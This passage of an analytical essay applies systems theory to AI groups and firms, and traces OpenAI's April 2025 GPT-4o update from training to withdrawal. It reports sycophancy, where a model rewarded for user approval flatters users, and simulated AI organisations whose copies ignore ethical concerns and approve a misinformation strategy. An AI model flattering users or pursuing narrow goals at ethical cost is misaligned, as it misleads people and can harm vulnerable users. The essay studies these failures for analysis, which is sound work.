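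Riedl ran 200 groups in each of three conditions. The first had plain instructions, the second gave each copy a personality and life story, and the third added an instruction to think about what the others might do. One of the scores was

score = I(group error now; group error next) − sum of I(each guess now; group error next)

where I is the number of bits that the first quantity carries about the second. A positive score means that the group's total error predicts its own future better than the individual guesses do when their separate contributions are added up.

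Only about 3.5% of the experiments were individually significant at the 5% level, fewer than chance alone would produce. Combined, they gave very strong evidence of a slight tendency across many groups, but not of a clear effect in any one group. Copies with personalities differed more consistently in how they guessed, and the instruction to think about others made groups more predictable. But in those groups, three copies together predicted the outcome no better than the best pair among them, and success rates did not differ significantly between the three conditions.

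Neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success, but groups with more of both did better (p = 0.014). This result gives modest support to earlier research on human teams, which had suggested that members need both a shared aim and different contributions. However, it comes from a single task that was designed to require complementary guesses.

A simpler explanation is that every copy reacted to the same "too high" or "too low" feedback, but the life stories gave them different starting habits. This is probably not the whole explanation, because the synergy scores stayed positive when Riedl compared them with a baseline without coordination. One could test it further by replacing the language models with ten simple programs that adjust their guesses by different fixed amounts.

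Riedl and Rosas propose a general rule that behaviour is emergent only if it carries synergistic information about the outcome of a task. They apply it to people working with an AI assistant, using an earlier study by Riedl and Weidmann. People in that study improved even on questions the assistant could not answer alone, so they were not simply copying its answers. The assistant may instead have reminded them of things they already knew. Riedl and Rosas count this as synergy too, because the knowledge appeared only when both took part. This makes the rule precise, but much easier to satisfy than most people would expect from the word "emergent".

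### When a team beats a single model

Riedl did not try to show that a group does better than one model. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single models with four kinds of team. In independent teams, members work separately and a program joins their answers. Centralised teams have a coordinator, decentralised teams debate, and hybrid teams have a coordinator and some direct discussion. The researchers tested 260 combinations of model, structure and type of task, giving single models and teams the same tools and overall computing budget.

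| Task | Single model's score | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +6% | −11% |
| Computer administration | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −39% | −70% |

The changes are relative to the single model's score. Across all tasks and structures, the average was −0.3%.

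The records of individual runs suggest why. In the Minecraft task, a single model could make a stone wall in three steps by looking up the recipe, moving the stone and crafting the wall. A centralised team gave the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to three different members, although only the crafting was necessary. In financial analysis, by contrast, members could study regulation, company filings and operations separately before the coordinator combined their findings.

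This fits Simon's account of nearly decomposable systems, which implies that dividing work helps when the parts depend little on one another. To test this prediction, someone would have to rate how separable the tasks are before running the teams. Kim and colleagues calculated a complexity score for each type of task, but financial analysis (0.407) and Minecraft planning (0.419) had almost the same score and opposite results. They explained the difference afterwards by how easily each task divides.

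Kim and colleagues also tried to predict performance from measures of coordination, such as the number of messages and the overlap between members' work. A formula with only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents explained 36.0% of the variation in results not used to fit it. The full formula, which added the coordination measures and many interaction terms, explained 37.3%. This improvement is much smaller than the variation in the figure from one part of the data to another. The full formula was more useful for choosing a structure, since it picked the best one in 87% of cases not used to fit it, against 54% for a formula based on ability alone.

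A simpler explanation for many of the losses is that team members share a fixed amount of computation, so every message uses some that could have gone towards solving the problem. When a single model already does well, teamwork has little room to make up for this. In these tests, teams tended to do worse than the single model once it succeeded more than about 45% of the time. Kim and colleagues could separate this effect from other effects of teamwork by giving the teams extra computation for messages only.

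### Simulated companies

A team of AI agents can also do its job better than a single agent but behave worse. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, gave 12 tasks to single copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and to organisations made of copies with different roles, such as research director or web-search intern. Ten of the tasks were to write a business proposal for a client whose goal was similar to one that real companies had been penalised by US regulators for pursuing in a harmful way. One client was a regional bank that wanted higher profits, which Countrywide Financial had pursued through discriminatory lending. The other two tasks were to write software, and in one of these a news service could get more views by recommending false stories.

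The organisations scored higher than single copies on business goals and lower on ethics. For proposals, another language model scored ethics on a seven-point scale, based on agreement with the principles that Anthropic publishes for Claude. Single copies scored 2.92 points higher than organisations. Part of the gap arose because single copies refused more often, but it was still 2.27 points among proposals that engaged with the request. Human raters who judged 74 of the proposals found a gap in the same direction.

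The transcripts suggest two causes. First, copies with narrow jobs, such as financial forecasting, did not consider ethics, while a single copy was given the whole request. Second, when some copies raised concerns by email, others ignored those concerns and left them out of later messages. In one run of the news task, a copy devised a strategy that maximised misinformation and asked a colleague to approve it. The colleague had written a more balanced program itself, but approved the strategy.

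Theories of group agency are consistent with this result but do not predict it. List and Pettit showed that a group's judgments can differ from those of its members, and Kulveit's idea of hierarchical agency allows levels to conflict, but neither implies that the group will be less ethical. Both would be equally consistent with a more cautious organisation. The simpler explanation is that narrow instructions hide the ethical problem, which could be tested by giving every copy the full request. Adding reviewers did not close the gap, as one would expect if they also checked only their own part.

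Shen and colleagues sampled 90 organisations with different sizes, roles and chains of command, and found that structure made little difference. Changing the model often had a large effect. With the newer Opus 4.5, the ethics gap on a scale from 0 to 1 shrank from 0.483 to 0.045 for business proposals and from 0.154 to 0.007 in a software task about treating hospital patients, but stayed at 0.142 in the news task. They found no general gap for two OpenAI models, although one of these scored low on ethics even when it worked alone.

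So in the proposals and the hospital task, the gap came from a weakness in Opus 4.1 that appeared only when copies of it worked together. In the news task, the organisation made a difference whichever Claude model did the work. An investigator who studied only the model or only the organisation would have missed one of these patterns.

Other recent work applies systems ideas to AI in institutions but presents no data. *From AGI to ASI* and *A Phylogeny of Agents* both discuss hypothetical firms run entirely by AI. Riedl and Rosas offer testable conjectures, for example that people who are good at inferring what others think will make more use of the parts of a model that combine information. The suggestion that an automated firm might have motives of its own is harder to test, because nobody has specified what would count as evidence for it.

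### A company that doubled its output

In real firms, the models, the tools and the staff's habits all change at once, so the evidence is harder to interpret. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double engineers' output within a year. The official measure of output was merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague normally reviews before it is merged into the program. The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

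The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer wrote 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. Part of the rise affected all developers at the same time, so it may have had causes other than AI. He and colleagues compared developers' output before and after they began using AI with that of other developers in the same month, and estimated that AI had multiplied output by about 1.46. Starting to use AI immediately raised output by only about 12%, and most of the rest of the increase was associated with greater use. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers do not seem to have met the target by splitting up their work.

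Reviewing did not keep pace with writing.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests across the company | 1 | 3.1 |
| People reviewing them | 1 | 1.5 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated review | 19% | 84% |

The first two rows are multiples of the starting level, and they imply that each reviewer had about twice as much to review. Humans consistently approved about half of all pull requests without comment, so the number of these approvals roughly doubled for the typical reviewer. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, which is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but reversals would not reveal code that is merely harder to maintain.

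### From written code to released software

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed the work further, to the point where users can obtain the finished software. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer in the same week of the previous year. Their estimates for developers who adopted every type of tool were:

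| Stage | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The number of new applications also rose in most of the four app marketplaces studied, but total use of new applications did not rise in any of them.

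The comparison between commits and releases is slightly unfair. In *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, an article for the MIT Sloan School of Management, Eastwood points out that the researchers did not calculate an effect on releases for the most autonomous tools, because these tools cannot release software directly. Excluding these tools, commits rose to 2.4 times the original level, still far more than the rise in releases.

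Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern by a bottleneck. AI produces code quickly, but people still have to review it, combine it with other work and decide when to release it. Their model contains a number called the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. They estimate it at 0.25, meaning that extra code is a poor substitute for human work. For a single stage in which code and human work have equal weight, the formula is

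output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human work⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent −3 comes from (0.25 − 1)/0.25. If both inputs start at 1, output is also 1. Doubling the code raises output to 1.21, and multiplying the code by ten raises it to 1.26. Even unlimited code would not raise it further than 1.26. Doubling both inputs would double output. The equal weights are only for illustration. The full model chains several such stages, so gains shrink at each one.

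### Is a bottleneck enough?

In the GitHub study, gains at one stage of work become smaller at the next. The bottleneck explanation accounts for this using only the stages and the people who carry them out, so it doesn't need the concept of emergence. Saying that the production process constrains its parts, as a systems theorist could, would add no prediction. Neither study measured how a product's parts connect, which is the subject of the mirroring hypothesis.

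Demirer and colleagues estimated the 0.25 from the same shrinking gains that the bottleneck is supposed to explain, so the figure describes the pattern more than it confirms the cause. Another explanation is that the stages are not comparable. AI tools may write longer code for the same purpose, and a developer who used to put ten changes into each release may now put in twenty. The amount of code and the number of changes could then grow much faster than the number of releases, even without a bottleneck. Counting the new features in each release would help to distinguish between the two explanations.

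At the software company, however, the bottleneck did not hold back the official measure. The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by only half, so a fixed review process should have produced a growing queue. Pull requests labelled as written by AI did take about 20% longer from first human review to merging. But the company also changed the process by sending more work to automated reviewers and, eventually, allowing automatic approval of some changes.

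Ashby's law of requisite variety comes close to predicting this, because it implies that the company would need more responses, a way to filter the changes, or a tolerance for less consistent results. The automated reviewers supplied extra responses. However, anyone who compared the number of pull requests with the number of reviewers could have made much the same forecast, and neither method predicts which solution a company will choose.

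A theory of adaptive organisations could still help explain that choice. The company's target counted merged pull requests and ignored the depth of review. If organisations keep whatever improves their measured performance, the theory would predict a decline in review rather than output. This is consistent with what happened, but He and colleagues studied only one company, and its managers may have thought that automated review was good enough. A stronger test would compare companies that count merged changes with companies that count faults found by customers. If both reduced human review equally as the volume of code grew, the choice of measure would explain little, and the shortage of reviewers would be enough to explain the reduction.

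## One failure traced through every level: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the language model that ChatGPT used by default. The update made ChatGPT flatter its users, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, meaning that a model tells people what they want to hear. A poor choice of measures probably contributed to the failure.

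*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the second of OpenAI's two public accounts, reports that the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, draw on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. They report that ChatGPT told a user who mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe" that the idea "has potential".

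### From training to withdrawal

In the later stages of training, OpenAI scores the model's answers with reward signals for correctness, safety, agreement with the Model Spec (OpenAI's published rules for its models' behaviour), and how much users like the answers. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and also changed the model's memory and how recent its data was. OpenAI wrote that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

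Engineers produced many versions of the update and kept a handful that scored well on intelligence and safety. They then ran A/B tests, giving different versions to different groups of users. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, users preferred the answers from a version known internally as HH and were more likely to return to it daily. OpenAI's offline tests, which use fixed sets of prompts, also looked good, but none of them measured sycophancy.

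Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to praise users and keep them talking. OpenAI launched the update despite these impressions because trial users had liked the model. It later described this decision as "the wrong call".

The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached all users on Friday. By Sunday, the company had concluded from complaints and internal data that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model processes before each conversation. On Monday it began to restore an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

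In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. In its second, on 2 May, it said it would change its release process by testing for sycophancy, giving hands-on testing more influence, and treating behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch even when A/B results were good. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early and to explain even small updates publicly.

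### Two loops with the same weakness

The first feedback loop ran through training:

user → thumbs-up or thumbs-down → reward signal → training → model → user

The second ran through the release decision:

trial users → preferences and return visits → launch decision → model for all users

The first loop selects among answers and the second among versions of the model. Even if training had not pushed the model towards flattery, choosing the version users liked best could still have meant choosing the most flattering one. Because both loops depended on whether users liked the model at the time, the release trial was a poor way to catch errors in the ratings.

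A simple example shows how harmless changes can combine badly. Suppose a candid answer about the café scores 0.8 on the main reward signal and 0.5 on predicted thumbs-ups, while a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. If v is the weight on thumbs-ups, the total reward is

(1 − v) × main score + v × thumbs-up score

| Weight on thumbs-ups | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.740 | 0.580 |
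| 35% | 0.695 | 0.640 |
| 50% | 0.650 | 0.700 |

The flattering answer scores higher once the weight exceeds about 43%. If the weight starts at 20% and two changes each add 15 points, either change alone leaves the candid answer ahead, but both together put the flattering answer ahead. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI has not published the real ones.

OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and neither account describes an experiment that removed one change at a time. The new ratings signal cannot be the whole cause. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the version OpenAI restored, known as GG, dated from late March and was also sycophantic. OpenAI kept GG to preserve its gains in mathematics, science and coding.

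### What training rewarded

The first loop is an example of Holland's credit assignment problem. Users rate an answer immediately, but the consequences of bad advice may take months to appear. Unlike Holland's bucket brigade, ChatGPT's rating system did not pass credit or blame back from later results, so a user's losses on a café would not have lowered the score of the answer that encouraged them.

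Someone who knew about the new signal and knew that people like flattery could have predicted that pleasing answers would become more common, whether or not they helped people. A researcher had already identified the risk of sycophantic models in 2021, and OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

The recommended fix is to reward later consequences, as any textbook account of reinforcement learning would also recommend, so Holland's theory is not essential here. Whether the fix works depends on which consequences the company measures. Lee (2026), in *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가*, describes a Stanford University experiment with 2,405 people. After one conversation with a flattering model, people were more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise, yet they trusted that model more and were keener to use it again. A company that rewarded long-term satisfaction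 or repeat visits could therefore still be rewarding flattery. It would need to measure something else, such as whether people who asked about a quarrel later made up.

Principal-agent theory, from economics, makes a similar prediction for people as well as models. It studies what happens when one party, the principal, relies on another, the agent, whose interests differ and whose work the principal cannot fully observe. ("Agent" here means someone who acts on another's behalf, a narrower meaning than in systems theory.) For example, a shop owner who pays a salesperson only by commission may get more sales but also more misleading promises.

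In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that, in jobs with several tasks, strong rewards for an easily measured task can draw effort away from tasks that are harder to measure. It may then be better to weaken the reward. In the café example, this means reducing the weight on thumbs-ups to below 43% or adding a measure of candour. Goodhart's law, the rule of thumb that a measure becomes less reliable once people treat it as a target, is a simpler form of this warning, but it doesn't cover how to change the weights.

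The theory applies at two levels. OpenAI relied on the model to help users but partly rewarded it for pleasing them. It also relied on its product managers to improve ChatGPT, and by April 2025 the share of users who came back daily or weekly had become an important measure of the managers' success. An economist could have predicted that both the model and the managers would favour what was measured over candour.

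The prediction doesn't require a model to want reward the way a salesperson wants a commission, because training makes high-scoring answers more common either way. A stronger objection is that principal-agent theory normally takes the principal's preferences as given. If the user is the principal, the model was giving them what they preferred, so the theory also needs to distinguish what users like now from what they would endorse later.

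### The warning before the release

Beer's viable system model directs attention to the second loop. Its five functions correspond roughly to the following parts of OpenAI's process:

| Function | At OpenAI | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | Training the model and running ChatGPT | Produced a version that users liked |
| Coordination | Combining changes from different teams | May have missed how the changes interacted |
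| Integration, with audit | Tests and expert checks | Had no sycophancy test, but testers raised concerns |
| Futures | Research on emotional reliance and related risks | Had not become part of the release process |
| Policy | The launch decision | Put the user data above the testers' concerns |

The failure is best attributed to the policy function, because the decision-makers received the testers' warning and overrode it. But another analyst could reasonably blame the audit for having no suitable test, or the weak connection between research and release. The model has no rule for choosing among these explanations.

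An analyst mapping the process in March 2025 could have predicted that research on sycophancy would have little influence on releases. But Beer's model would not have helped them see that this gap mattered more than the many others in a fast-growing company. The obvious fix is to connect the research to the release tests. OpenAI could have achieved the same result more simply by testing each update against every rule in the Model Spec, which already discouraged sycophancy.

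Yolles's distinction between hard and soft descriptions fits the disagreement over HH. The A/B results were a hard description, based on ratings and return visits. The testers' sense that something was off was a soft description, because nobody had measured what bothered them, but it was the better guide in this case.

Yolles recommends balancing the two kinds of description, but this gives no definite prediction of which will be right when they conflict. The fix would be to give testers' judgements more weight. Managers need no theory of complexity to do that, but they do need to know how often the testers are right. If testers had felt uneasy about nine of the last ten updates and eight of those had turned out well, their unease about HH would have been weak evidence. OpenAI's accounts do not include the testers' track record.

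OpenAI later developed a numerical score for sycophancy, which turned much of what the testers had sensed into a hard attribute.

### Accidents as failures of control

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, introduced STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes) in 2004 to address how such a failure gets past every safeguard. *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* treats safety as an emergent property of a whole system, since nobody can tell whether a valve is safe without knowing what it is connected to. In this view, an accident happens when a hierarchy of controls fails to enforce a safety constraint. The hierarchy runs from legislatures and regulators through managers to operators and machines. Each level imposes constraints on the one below and needs feedback about whether they are working.

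An accident can therefore happen even if no component breaks. In 2014 a reactor exploded at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, the Netherlands. Leveson, in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), explains that the plant's safety devices worked as designed. One closed a gas outlet to keep liquid out of the exhaust system, but this trapped gas and increased the pressure. Operators and designers believed that the chemical used to warm the reactor could not react with the catalyst. Earlier tests had shown this, but nobody repeated them after the catalyst's composition changed.

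Following Ashby, Leveson gives four conditions for control. A controller needs a goal, a way to affect the system, a model of the system and a way to find out its current state. At OpenAI, the people who approved the release met two of them:

- **Goal:** present. The Model Spec discouraged sycophancy.
- **Ability to act:** present. They could have withheld the update.
- **Model of the system:** wrong. They took users' approval in a short trial as good evidence that the update was good for users.
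- **Knowledge of its state:** incomplete. They had the testers' impressions but no measurement of sycophancy.

The levels above and below had problems too. In training, the reward for pleasing users was probably too strong compared with the main reward signal. Management had not made sycophancy a reason to block a launch. Neither of OpenAI's accounts mentions a regulator that had to approve the update. Post-release monitoring worked, but only once the update had reached everyone.

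STPA, Leveson's method for finding hazards in advance, starts from harmful actions that a controller might take. Here an analyst would have listed "approve a sycophantic version" and asked what information would prevent it. They would have found that a sycophantic version could pass every formal test, which would have shown that the failure was possible, but not that it was likely. The fix is a sycophancy test that can block a launch. Checking updates against the Model Spec would also lead to this test, but an analyst using STAMP would also ask who must act on a bad result.

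Some evidence suggests that STPA can find problems before anyone knows about them. Leveson describes a comparison at a fertiliser plant that had had a hydrogen fire. Before the plant opened, a team using HAZOP, an established method that looks for deviations such as "no flow", had recommended 436 actions but missed a cause of the fire. A smaller team later applied STPA to the original design information, without knowing about the fire, and identified its causes. The test was well designed, but it covers one plant, and Leveson, who invented STPA, has an interest in the result. A long enough list of hazards will also include most real accidents, so a fair comparison needs to count false alarms.

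### The five tools side by side

| Tool | Prediction before the release | Recommended fix | Simpler way to reach the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holland's credit assignment | Pleasing answers will spread, even if they do harm later | Reward later consequences | Ordinary reinforcement learning |
| Principal-agent theory | The model and managers will favour what is measured over candour | Give ratings less weight, or measure candour | Goodhart's law, for the warning only |
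| Beer's five functions | Research on sycophancy will have little influence on releases | Connect the research to release tests | Test every rule in the Model Spec |
| Yolles's hard and soft descriptions | Nothing definite | Weigh testers' judgements alongside the numbers | Ask testers and record how often they are right |
| STAMP | A sycophantic version could pass every test | A sycophancy test that can block a launch | Test every rule in the Model Spec, but this leaves out who must act |

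A single case analysed in hindsight cannot confirm any of these theories, because the analyst already knows what went wrong and can choose the facts that fit. If the update had made ChatGPT rude instead, an analyst could still have used Beer's model to identify a missing test, STAMP to identify a missing constraint, and Yolles's distinction to identify a neglected impression. Holland's theory and principal-agent theory are easier to refute, because they imply a particular direction of change once we know what users reward.

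In a fairer test, researchers would give analysts the documents written before each of several releases, some successful and some not. The analysts would predict which releases had failed and how, without knowing the results. A control group would receive only a short checklist.

### Did the fixes work?

Restoring GG removed the worst behaviour but left a sycophantic model in use. Fortune (2025) reported that, according to experts, a full solution would need deeper changes to training. OpenAI made such a change for GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal.

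On a fixed set of prompts, the sycophancy score fell 64%, from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model. In early trials with real users, sycophantic answers were 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users. The trials are the more convincing evidence of improvement. However, OpenAI trained the model to do well on a sycophancy score, so it may have learned to avoid the flattery that the score detects more than the flattery it misses.

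Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the non-profit Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford also judged GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it missed harmful patterns that developed over long conversations. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) describes a further update in October that reduced unsatisfactory responses to people in distress by 65–80%. The New York Times had found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. The newspaper does not attribute these cases to HH, which was available for only a few days.

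The commercial pressure returned, as principal-agent theory would suggest. Some users complained that GPT-5 was cold. *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes the company's announcement that it was making the model "warmer and friendlier" and that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model was not connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. The new tests may have kept this pressure from making the model more sycophantic, but the incentive to please users remained.

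OpenAI's written rules have also become more explicit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes their warning that a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" fails its users when they need it most. Evidence from the wider industry is less encouraging. Lee reports that 11 models from several companies endorsed users' conduct 49 percentage points more often than people did. According to Губайловский, in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, another Stanford study found that almost half of language models' known weaknesses disappeared, on average within 16 months of first being described in a paper, but three grew worse, including the tendency to agree with users. These findings cover many models, so they do not show whether OpenAI's fixes lasted. To show that, OpenAI could publish results from the same sycophancy test for every release and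 have outside researchers write new prompts each time.
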